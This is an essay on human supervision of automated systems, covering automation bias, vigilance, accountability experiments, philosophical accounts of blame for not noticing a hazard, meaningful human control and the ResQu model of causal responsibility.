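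Inserting test faults makes faults less rare for the supervisor. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They interrupted a search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. This kept people willing to report targets when targets became rare again.

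Signal detection theory can be used to estimate roughly how much an employer could gain by planting errors. The reviewer of 100,000 letters in the earlier example catches 21 of the 100 that contain serious errors, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose the employer plants about 900 more faulty letters, so that one letter in 100 contains an error, and the reviewer adjusts perfectly. The ideal β falls from 999 to 99, and the reviewer now catches 49 of the 100 genuine errors. The reviewer also flags about 120 sound letters, up from 7, and has 900 extra letters to read.

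The reviewer has become more willing to report errors but no better at recognising them. Planted faults also have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them afterwards. This is easy for letters and X-ray images, and could be done for an AI agent's code. Planting a stationary lorry on a motorway would be too dangerous, so drivers would have to face test faults in a simulator.

### Making people check the advice

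A supervisor can make a judgement before seeing a machine's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with a task modelled on RisCanvi, a system that Spanish prisons use to assess risk. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged the guilt of defendants with help from a supposed AI system that made errors. People were less accurate when they saw the wrong advice first than when they had to make their own judgement first.

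The participants were ordinary people rather than prison officials, and the experiment was about wrong advice, so it didn't measure how often people who have already decided reject good advice. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the machine was meant to save. A doctor reading a scan may have time to do that, but a programmer can't write the whole program before looking at the agent's version.

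In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways to slow people down, such as making them decide before seeing the advice or wait for it to appear. These reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a maker that sells on convenience has a reason to leave them out.

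Explanations of a machine's recommendations can help a supervisor catch errors, but they can also give the supervisor a reason to stop checking. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used maze puzzles and found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made it much easier to verify the answer than to solve the puzzle alone. An employer should therefore ask whether an explanation makes a recommendation quicker to check, since a page of fluent reasoning may make it slower.

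Training works better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. In their study of complacency, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also compared two kinds of training. All 24 participants learned that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make mistakes in practice sessions. That group later checked more of the necessary readings. They still didn't check everything, and the experiment was too small and too short to show whether the habit would last through a year of correct diagnoses.

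Some improvements need no new technology. The experiments on vigilance and complacency support giving supervisors regular breaks and fewer competing tasks, and the data-labelling experiment suggests having one person flag errors and another fix them. These changes all take working time, which deployers usually buy the machine to save.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

An employer may prefer to tell supervisors that they will be held responsible for any mistake. This costs almost nothing, and the best-known experiment on the subject suggests that it can work.

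In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again gave students a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Other students were accountable for a narrower part of the job, such as how fast they responded, or for nothing.

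Students who were accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer errors of omission (missing events) and commission (following wrong advice). Accountability for other parts of the job did not have this benefit. Being accountable for speed, for example, gives a person little reason to stop and read the gauges.

This is evidence that people can do something about automation bias, since students who were not held accountable made some errors they could have avoided. The fall in missed events is notable because Mackworth's volunteers did not improve when he urged them in advance to be alert. Accountability may have changed the students' method as much as their effort, leading them to check the gauges regularly instead of waiting for the aid. But they were working in a laboratory and knew that the interview would soon follow.

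In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers made some of the professional pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Accountability may help when people actually feel it, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect of making them accountable.

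Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them feel responsible. *Check the box!* describes one reason, the diffusion of responsibility. People who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to the others. This can also happen when people share a task with a machine. In the paper's experiment, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not.

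Research on other kinds of judgement helps to explain the mixed results. In their review of it, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some forms of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how they reached the decision. They should not know what the audience wants to hear, because people who know this tend to say it.

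*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* similarly concludes from earlier studies that accountability reduced bias only if people knew about it before the task, and only where the bias came from neglecting relevant information. That description fits errors of commission well, since the operator could have read the gauge that contradicted the automation, but it fits a driver's wandering mind poorly.

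Even accountability for the process does not always help. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from accountability for either process or outcome. It studied moral judgements, which are very different from watching a gauge, so it is evidence only against the claim that accountability works everywhere.

### From accountability to liability

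Legal liability is probably weaker than the accountability in these experiments. Skitka's students expected an interview after the session whatever happened. A supervisor faces legal consequences only if she misses a failure, the failure causes harm and somebody sues.

For drivers, a crash and any blame for it are remote prospects. The Wall Street Journal cites 32 reported crashes since 2021 in which Ford's automation may have been on, while Ford claims more than half a billion miles of hands-free driving. Taken at face value, these figures give one reported crash in about 16 million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 hands-free miles a year would have one every 1,600 years. Many crashes go unreported, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same systems, but even ten times as many crashes would mean one every 160 years for that driver. Looking at the screen, however, benefits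 the driver immediately and on every trip.

Drivers also have a strong reason to watch the road already, because they are in the car. If the danger of a crash at 75 mph does not hold a driver's attention, the threat of paying damages may add little. But both Ford drivers escaped with minor injuries while three other people died, so a driver does not suffer all the harm a mistake causes. An office reviewer may suffer none of it, so the threat of consequences could do more to keep a reviewer attentive.

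In signal detection terms, liability makes a miss worse for the supervisor. If the reviewer of the letters treats a miss as ten times worse than before, the ideal criterion moves as far as it did when the employer planted 900 errors. Errors caught and false alarms both rise by about as much as they did then. Unless the employer also allows time for more careful reading, the likely result is more caution and a longer queue.

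Drivers in the IIHS trial quickly learned to trigger fewer escalated warnings, which came within seconds of their actions. Criminologists have similarly found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, as Daniel Nagin explains in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). This suggests that small, prompt penalties for conduct that supervisors can control, such as a lockout after repeated phone use, are more promising than a large claim for damages after a rare crash. Such penalties will improve supervision only if drivers have to watch the road to avoid them, since Tesla's drivers also learned to do only what the steering wheel sensor required.

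Deployers such as hospitals and software companies can come closer to what worked in the laboratory by sampling decisions at random, including ones that turned out well, and asking reviewers what evidence they checked. Reviewers would then know that they may be asked about any case, and that a correct answer won't be enough if they didn't check it. No experiment has yet shown that this keeps people careful over months of supervising a reliable machine, but it meets more of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions than a lawsuit does.

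The threat of blame is most likely to change deliberate choices. The Philadelphia driver could have decided not to drive after drinking, and the San Antonio driver could have waited to look at the directions. The threat can do much less for a supervisor who is trying to watch and doesn't notice her attention has lapsed. Neither Ford driver could change a timer that a 0.2-second glance at the road would reset, but Ford could change it in every new car, which is part of the economic case for moving liability to manufacturers.

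## When is a person to blame for not noticing?

Two delivery drivers, Ruth and Tom, are using partial driving automation in separate vans on a quiet motorway. Nothing has happened for 40 minutes. Each van then fails to recognise a stationary lorry, each driver brakes too late, and each crash injures the lorry's driver. Ruth was looking at the road, but her mind had wandered. Tom was reading a message on his phone.

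Most people would blame Tom more than Ruth. Explaining why is harder, because neither knew the lorry was there and neither wanted to hit it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be to blame for something they didn't notice, and on some of their views Tom might not be to blame either.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The person must have had enough control over what she did (the control condition), and she must have been aware of certain things (the knowledge condition). These may include what she was doing, why it was wrong, what might result and what she could have done instead.

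Ruth seems to fail the knowledge condition completely. She didn't know that she was failing to brake for a lorry, so she couldn't have known that this was wrong. Tom didn't know about the lorry either, but he knew he was reading his phone while in charge of a moving van. Some philosophers think he meets the condition only if he also believed that this kind of crash could happen. Others think it is enough if he realised that somebody might get hurt.

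In *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons draws a similar line between negligently creating an unreasonable risk and negligently failing to be aware of one. Tom created a risk by picking up his phone. If Ruth was negligent at all, it was only in failing to be aware of something.

Many philosophers also hold that "ought" implies "can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant. On this view, if Ruth could not have noticed the lorry, it is false that she ought to have noticed it, even if the van's manual requires it. But "can" is ambiguous. Ruth has good eyesight and knows how to drive, so in a general sense she can notice a lorry. It is less clear that she could have noticed this one while her attention was elsewhere.

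People also can't notice things at will. The philosopher George Sher writes that becoming aware is "not something we do but something that happens to us". Ruth can turn her eyes to the road, take a break or switch off the automation, but she can't decide to notice a lorry, because she would already have to know it was there. A Level 2 driver is supposed to both look and notice, but the duty to look fits the principle much better.

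### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to react when a child steps into the road, but she may still be to blame because she could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". On this view, a person is to blame for a lapse if it resulted from an earlier choice for which she was to blame, and she could have foreseen roughly what might follow.

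Tracing is easy in Tom's case because he chose to pick up his phone a few seconds before the crash. Ruth may be partly to blame for her lapse if she had slept only three hours or skipped a break her employer offered. If she slept well and took every break, there is no earlier choice to blame her for.

An investigator might instead find that somebody else's choice contributed. For example, Ruth's manager may have scheduled a six-hour drive with no breaks. That is a reason to blame the manager, and Ruth is less to blame if she had no say in the schedule.

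In a chapter on soldiers who work with AI systems, Kate Devitt argues that people are not to blame if others misinformed them or told them too little, unless they prevented others from informing them properly. A soldier who approves a target because the system has mislabelled a school may therefore be blameless, though perhaps not if they skipped the briefing on the system's known mistakes.

### The sceptics

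Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman accept tracing but think it rarely leads to anyone who is to blame. They argue that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. People cannot choose what to believe, so blame for ignorance must come from something they did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading the manual. But a person is to blame for not reading the manual only if she knew at the time that she ought to read it. If she didn't know that either, Rosen and Zimmerman look for an even earlier choice.

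The search ends only at a choice the person made while believing it to be wrong, all things considered. Rosen calls such an act "the only possible locus of original responsibility". These acts are probably uncommon, and it is hard to establish afterwards what a person believed. Rosen and Zimmerman conclude that much ordinary blame for unwitting wrongs is unjustified.

On this view, Ruth is almost certainly blameless. Tom is to blame if he thought "I really shouldn't do this" when he picked up the phone. If he thought the van could manage for a few seconds, he is to blame only if he formed that belief through an earlier choice that he knew was wrong. Such beliefs may be common, since nearly all the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiment had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

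Most philosophers reject this result, though they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Zimmerman requires the person to be consciously thinking that the act is wrong. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about it. If Tom has known for years that phones distract drivers, he can act against that knowledge without bringing it to mind. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can also be to blame for going ahead while unsure whether the act is wrong, so Tom could be to blame even if he only suspected that reading the message was wrong.

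Zimmerman also denies that the consequences of an act add anything to a person's blame for deciding to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. If he is right, Tom is no more to blame than a driver who reads the same message on the same road and meets no lorry. An employer who punishes only the drivers who crash would then be treating equally blameworthy people differently.

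### Hart on capacity and fair opportunity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people could be to blame for what they failed to notice. He was answering lawyers who believed that punishing someone for an inadvertent mistake amounted to strict liability. In a passage Greenberg quotes in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Hart argued that the state should punish only people who had "the normal capacities, physical and mental, for doing what the law requires" and a fair opportunity to use them.

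Hart's innovation was to include mental capacities, such as remembering, thinking before acting and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone who has these capacities and doesn't use them could have acted differently, even if she was unaware of the danger. Hart would accept that a person "could not have helped it" if there was evidence of a defective memory, for example, or if repeated instruction had made no difference.

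Ruth has normal capacities, so her case depends on whether she had a fair opportunity to use them. She had been watching for 40 minutes, and the van rarely made mistakes and gave no warning. The same was true for Tom, so if these conditions deprived Ruth of a fair opportunity to notice the lorry, they deprived him of one too. But he did have a fair opportunity to leave his phone alone. On Hart's account, then, picking up the phone is a better reason to blame Tom than failing to notice the lorry.

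Greenberg raises a problem for this approach. When we ask whether someone could have noticed a danger, we have to decide which facts about her situation to keep the same. Ruth could easily have noticed the lorry if she had been fully rested and alert, but not in the exact state of attention she was in. We can't tell from Hart's principle which comparison is right. We also risk saying that someone lacked a fair opportunity whenever we feel that she wasn't to blame, which wouldn't explain why she wasn't.

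Research on attention can help with the second problem. An investigator can establish the length of the watch, the breaks, the competing tasks, the warnings and how long the hazard was visible without first deciding whether Ruth is to blame. Experiments can then estimate how people perform under those conditions. Someone still has to decide how poor the conditions must be before the opportunity to notice stops being fair.

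Greenberg also argues that capacity and opportunity are not enough for blame. In *State v Williams*, an American case from 1971, a court convicted two parents of manslaughter after their baby died from an infected tooth. They thought it was an ordinary toothache, and were afraid the authorities would take him away if they took him to a doctor. They had recognised illness in him before, so they probably had the capacity to see how serious this was. But Greenberg doesn't think their mistake reflects badly on them in the way blame requires.

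Greenberg thinks that a failure must also show ill will or too little concern for other people to deserve blame. This explains the difference between the two drivers well. Tom put a message ahead of other people's safety. Ruth's wandering mind doesn't show ill will or a lack of concern, and she might care a great deal about the people she could hurt. Greenberg applies this requirement only to blame and punishment, because a person may owe compensation for a mistake that doesn't reflect badly on her.

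Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for forgetting. In an example from Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She is held up for hours by a dispute there and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is to blame, but Greenberg disagrees. Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her because they see the terrible result and wrongly infer that she didn't care. But Samuel Murray and colleagues (2019) found that people's judgements in such cases depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, which is closer to Hart's view.

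### Raz on secure competence

Joseph Raz tried to explain responsibility for mistakes without deciding whether the person could have avoided that particular mistake. In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), he argued that each of us has a "domain of secure competence", made up of the things we can do easily and reliably, such as walking across a room, reading a sign or remembering to check the brakes. In his view, we are responsible when our powers of reasoning or memory go wrong within this domain, but not when something has blocked those powers altogether, as in sleep, or when the task would have taken extraordinary effort.

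Raz thought people have a reason to want this responsibility. A driver who forgets to check her brakes and runs into the car in front could say that her memory failed. But if she accepts responsibility, she affirms that she is able to check her brakes. Our sense of who we are depends partly on such abilities, and excusing every lapse would treat us as if we lacked them.

*Nobody's Perfect* (Herstein, 2019) describes negligence as falling short of one's secure competence, meaning what one can do reliably and fairly easily. Being able to do something occasionally is not enough. Herstein gives the example of an easy basketball shot that he can sometimes make. If he tries several times and misses, he has not been negligent, but a professional who missed that many easy shots might be. Fatigue and illness can temporarily take away secure competence.

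Whether Ruth is to blame then depends on how we describe her task. Noticing a stationary lorry is probably within her competence when she is driving by hand, but it may not be after she has watched a van drive itself for 40 minutes, because the experiments suggest that many people can't do this reliably. Leaving a phone alone is within Tom's competence on any plausible description.

In *Razian Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Manuel Vargas calls Raz's idea "suggestive but unclear" for related reasons. A competence is hard to specify precisely, and it is unclear whether to judge it from the person's own point of view or from outside. The choice of viewpoint matters because supervisors can be overconfident. The professional pilots in the 1998 engine-fire study shut down an engine because of an alert alone, then insisted that they would not do so. If we judged their competence by their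 own confidence, we would hold them to an ability they had just shown they lacked.

Even people with a secure competence occasionally make mistakes. Suppose Ruth catches 99 per cent of faults, far more than most people in the experiments, and meets 100 faults in her career. If the misses are independent, she has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. Raz could still hold her responsible for that miss. Greenberg would reply that she can be responsible for a slip without being to blame for it, since careful people have slips too.

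### An argument for limiting blame

We can combine these ideas with the research on attention in an argument that some supervisors are not to blame for what they miss:

1. A person is to blame for failing to notice something only if she had the capacity and a fair opportunity to notice it, or lost them through an earlier choice for which she is to blame.
2. During a long, quiet watch over a reliable machine, even careful people have lapses of attention that they can't reliably prevent by trying harder.
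3. A supervisor who misses a fault because of such a lapse did not have a fair opportunity to notice it.
4. Some of these supervisors made no earlier choice for which they are to blame and which led to the lapse.
5. Therefore, some supervisors who miss a fault are not to blame for missing it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is only about blame, so these supervisors, their employers or the machine's maker might still have to pay for the harm. It also doesn't establish how many supervisors it applies to.

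The first premise is a version of Hart's principle with tracing added. Greenberg would accept it but also require ill will or too little concern, which would protect more supervisors from blame.

The evidence for the second premise is better for some jobs than for others. Urging Mackworth's volunteers in advance to be alert did not help, but holding Skitka's students accountable did, perhaps because they checked the gauges more systematically. A reviewer of letters can reread a page or work through a checklist, if she has time. A driver can't go back and look at the road again, so the premise is more plausible for drivers.

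The step from the second premise to the third is the most open to dispute. Even though Ruth could not reliably prevent lapses, she may still have had a fair opportunity to avoid this one.

### Averages and individuals

A critic could say that averages do not show what Ruth was capable of. In the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. Perhaps Ruth could have done the same and was simply careless.

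The critic is right that averages can't prove that Ruth lacked the capacity. Suppose 28 per cent of drivers miss a stationary vehicle in conditions like hers. Every driver might have a 28 per cent chance of missing it each time, or 28 drivers in every 100 might always miss it and the rest always see it. Testing each driver once would give the same average in both cases.

If some drivers always miss it and Ruth is one of them, she lacked the capacity to notice it. If every driver has the same chance of noticing it, she has an ability that works 72 per cent of the time, and it failed this time. Sher counts someone as capable of noticing something if she would have noticed it in an appropriate range of similar situations. By that standard, 72 per cent may well be enough. Levy objects that if chance determines whether such an ability works, we cannot reasonably expect it to work on any particular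 occasion.

To estimate how often Ruth notices obstacles, researchers could have her repeat the drive many times in a simulator, with obstacles appearing rarely and unpredictably. Her record at work might help too, but it could mislead if her ability has since declined, or if she failed in the past only because she didn't care enough to try.

Without such evidence, we should be reluctant to blame Ruth. Careful people miss things at a known and substantial rate, so her miss doesn't prove that she was careless, even though the average doesn't prove that she was incapable of noticing. The case for blame gets stronger as that rate falls. If only one attentive driver in 10,000 would have missed the lorry, we would have good reason to suspect that she wasn't attentive.

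### Accepting the task

Another objection is that Ruth, unlike a passer-by, accepted a duty to watch the van, and her employer pays her for it. Gardner (2017), in *The negligence standard*, distinguishes the basic responsibility everyone has as a functioning human being from the responsibility a particular person has for a particular task. Ruth clearly has the second kind for her van.

When Ruth accepted the task, she took on duties she can fulfil, such as looking at the road, taking her breaks and telling her employer if she keeps losing concentration. Accepting it did not make her better at noticing things. If I promise to lift a car and fail, I may be to blame for making the promise, but not for being too weak to keep it.

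So the objection succeeds if Ruth knew she couldn't do the job. A driver who has fallen asleep on this route twice and tells nobody is to blame for carrying on. But most drivers have probably never heard of the vigilance decrement, and because the van hardly ever fails, they have little reason to doubt themselves. The maker and the employer are better placed to know about the research. Ruth may also have had little choice if she would have lost her job for refusing to use the automation.

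### Chosen distraction

A third objection is that many supervisors choose to be distracted. This is true, so the fourth premise covers only some supervisors, and the argument does not excuse Tom.

Even so, it can be hard to tell what a supervisor chose. Ruth may have realised that her mind was wandering and let it wander, which would make her conduct closer to Tom's than it first appears. Tom may have been reading a message from his employer's dispatcher, who expects an answer within a minute. In that case the employer shares the blame, because it gave him two duties that he could not safely do together. The San Antonio driver chose to read directions on a screen, but Ford had made that easy by building the screen into the car.

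Investigators also need evidence. A phone record might show that Tom opened a message 5 seconds before the crash, but no similar record would show when Ruth's mind began to wander. If employers and courts blame only the distractions they can prove, they will sometimes excuse a driver who was deliberately daydreaming. That seems better than blaming everyone who misses something, because it limits blame to conduct people can control.

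Tom might have missed the lorry even without the phone, as Ruth did. This bears on how much of the crash was his doing, but he still risked other people's safety for no good reason.

### The responsibility gap

If Ruth is not to blame for the crash, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Traditionally, the maker or operator answers for what a machine does, because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that its programmers did not write and that neither they nor its operator could predict. The operator may also be unable to step in fast enough. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible for the result, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

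This conclusion depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Engineers at the van's maker could predict that the software would miss some stationary vehicles and that some drivers would fail to notice, though nobody there could have predicted that it would miss this lorry on this day. Ford knew that its cruise control would not slow for some stationary cars at motorway speeds, because the company had designed it that way. If this general foresight is enough for blame, many apparent gaps in responsibility disappear, although it may be hard to identify who in a large company made the decision.

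Sometimes nobody is to blame. The maker may have tested the machine thoroughly, the employer may have staffed it properly and the supervisor may have done her best. This also happens without automation, for example when a healthy-looking tree falls on a car. Blaming the supervisor simply because she was nearest to the controls would be a mistake.

### Meaningful human control

One response to the gap is to build machines so that people always keep enough control to answer for them. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. The idea has since spread to cars and medicine, but Liu and Xu note that it has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

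The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the term more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for what they do through a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, and adapted it into two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Everyone involved with Ruth's van wants it to avoid hitting people, and it fails to respond to that reason when it drives on towards the lorry. Reliable automatic braking would do more to meet this condition than reminding Ruth to pay attention. Having her in the driver's seat does little to meet it if she is unlikely to notice the failure.

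The tracing condition requires that what the machine does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This differs from tracing a lapse to an earlier choice because the condition must be met before anything goes wrong.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Ruth may know that people will hold her responsible for the van, but not know that it can miss stationary vehicles. An engineer may know what the van misses, but believe that avoiding a crash is the driver's job. If nobody involved has both kinds of understanding, the van fails the condition even though it has a driver.

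A person can exercise meaningful control without watching the machine continuously. Devitt discusses Miller's (2020) definition of meaningful control over weapons as the control commanders need to prevent violations of the laws of war. Commanders must understand a weapon's purpose and limits, and restrict where and for how long it operates. They decide this before the weapon is active, when they have time to think. An employer could do something similar by allowing the van's automation only on roads where it has proved reliable.

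### Matching responsibility to what a person can do

Frank Flemisch and colleagues offered designers a simpler check in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (2012). They compare a person's ability to control the machine, her authority to do so, the control she actually exercises and her responsibility for the result. The four should be consistent. In particular, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

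Ruth has full authority, since she can brake whenever she likes, and her employer gives her full responsibility, but her ability to notice when she needs to brake is much more limited. Her employer can correct this mismatch by improving that ability, for example with shorter drives and better warnings, or by holding her responsible for less. By contrast, a robotaxi company's remote agent may understand the scene perfectly well but can only give advice, which the car may not follow, so she shouldn't have full responsibility for what it does.

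*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a supervisor needs: enough power to change what the system does, suitable access to information about the situation, the self-control to decide what to do and carry it out, and intentions that fit the role.

Tom had working brakes, a clear view of the road and the self-control to put down his phone, but he did not act on the intentions his job required. Ruth had the right intentions, working brakes and a view of the road, but she could not see whether the van had detected the lorry, and she had only partial control over her attention.

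Sterz and colleagues argue that their first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective supervisor is morally responsible for what the system does and has the right intentions. An employer therefore can't easily rely on Ruth as a safeguard and then, after a crash, defend her by saying that nobody could have noticed the lorry. If it would be unfair to blame her for missing it, she was not an effective safeguard against it. The employer could have found this out before the crash by testing its drivers in a simulator after 40 quiet minutes.

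## How much of the outcome is the supervisor's doing?

Tom is to blame for reading his phone, but that leaves open whether reading it made any difference to the crash. This is a question of causal responsibility, which is how much a person's actions determined the outcome.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a score from 0 to 1 for the person's share of what a person and a machine do together. They worried that armies and companies would meet demands for human involvement by adding a person who changes almost nothing.

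### The ResQu formula

The score is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about what will happen. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because we already know the result. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, since we would usually guess right. For an outcome Z that takes each value z with probability p(z):

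H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose we then learn everything about the machine's part, Y, which includes its readings, its analysis and its choice. Any uncertainty that remains about the outcome, written H(Z | Y), must come from the person. The ResQu score is the remaining uncertainty as a share of the total:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The score is 0 if we can predict the outcome exactly from the machine's part, and 1 if knowing the machine's part doesn't help us predict it at all. "Outcome" here means the action the person and machine carry out, such as approving a loan, rather than any harm that follows.

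### What the score leaves out

Take a clerk who has the final say on loan applications. An AI program recommends approving half of them and rejecting the other half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the clerk always follows the program, the score is 0. If the clerk departs from it at random 5 per cent of the time, approvals and rejections are still equally common, but the recommendation no longer settles the decision. The remaining uncertainty is:

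−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The score is therefore about 0.29, although the clerk changed only one decision in 20, and did so for no reason. The score counts random errors as influence, so a clerk who corrected real mistakes in 5 per cent of cases, divided evenly between approvals and rejections, would get the same score. A clerk who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 1.

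It also doesn't count failures to act. A clerk who never opens the applications scores 0, as does one who reads each of them carefully and finds nothing to change, and one whose employer allows no time to read them. This is a serious gap for our purposes because supervisors mostly get into trouble for not stepping in.

The score also depends on which cases we average over. In the Volvo test-track experiment, the car did the same thing on every drive, so whether it avoided the obstacle depended entirely on the driver, and the drivers' score would be 1. Ruth's van brakes for nearly everything by itself, so her score over a year of ordinary driving would be close to 0. Neither number measures how much of a particular crash was the driver's doing. Douer and Meyer designed the score mainly to help people compare systems in advance, and an average is better suited to that than to investigating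 an accident.

### Better machines leave people less to contribute

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. The person and the machine each have a d′, which measures how well they can tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's score is below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to 0. When the person and the machine are equally able, the person scores about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor.

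The person in these calculations is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. Following a much better judge is usually right, so a low score is not a sign of laziness. But it does mean that requiring human approval may add very little human judgement.

The operator contributes more when they weigh mistakes differently from the machine's designers. They might think killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed, and so demand much stronger evidence before firing. If the two thresholds differ more than tenfold, the operator's score can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, even when the machine is three times as sensitive.

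The model gives the same score whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless somebody stops it, because it does not account for time. In practice, when the operator looks away, a weapon that needs approval cannot fire, but the other kind still can. The model also assumes that a person's ability stays constant, but Mackworth's volunteers showed that it does not. The model therefore fits somebody checking cases at a desk better than somebody watching a motorway.

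### What people contributed and what they felt

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how well the model describes real people. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green light showed an automatic aid's classification of the item. The task was hard for some students and easier for others, and every student worked with both a poor aid and a good one. The predicted scores assume that the student makes the best possible use of the aid, while the measured scores are based on what the students did.

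| Student's ability | Aid's ability | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were roughly right except when poor inspectors worked with a good aid. These inspectors should have followed the aid nearly always, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it too often. Their d′ with the aid was 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and rely on the aid. Much of what counted as their extra contribution consisted of mistakes, like that of the clerk who departs from the program at random.

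In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version of the task. They again overruled a good aid too often, scoring 43 per cent instead of the predicted 12. When an equally sensitive aid called items defective far too readily, their score rose to 85 per cent, against a predicted 73. So people rely less on a machine whose priorities differ from their own, as the model predicts.

The students also rated their own contribution, for example by saying whether they had relied more on the aid than on their own judgement. Across the six combinations of student and aid, the average ratings closely followed the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.94. People seem to have a fair idea of how much they contribute, although this is based on only six averages. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had actually contributed.

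People can know they contributed little to an outcome without feeling free of responsibility for it. Poor inspectors with the good aid rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, but their agreement that a human "remains responsible" for the work averaged 4.3. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But the questions covered different things, and rescaling could hide a general tendency to judge others more harshly.

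### A ruined tank of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor shows that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and shows a full tank as empty. If the operator acts on that reading, the detergent ruins the milk.

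Checking a tank by hand takes 15 minutes and costs the dairy about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs about 5,040 shekels. When an alert reports that a tank is empty, it is correct 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank is empty is still about 99.8 per cent. Flushing it therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking costs nearly 750. The best policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a ResQu score of 0.

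The researchers asked five employees about an imaginary case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief considered him fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. In another case, the operator checked the alert, which turned out to be correct. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

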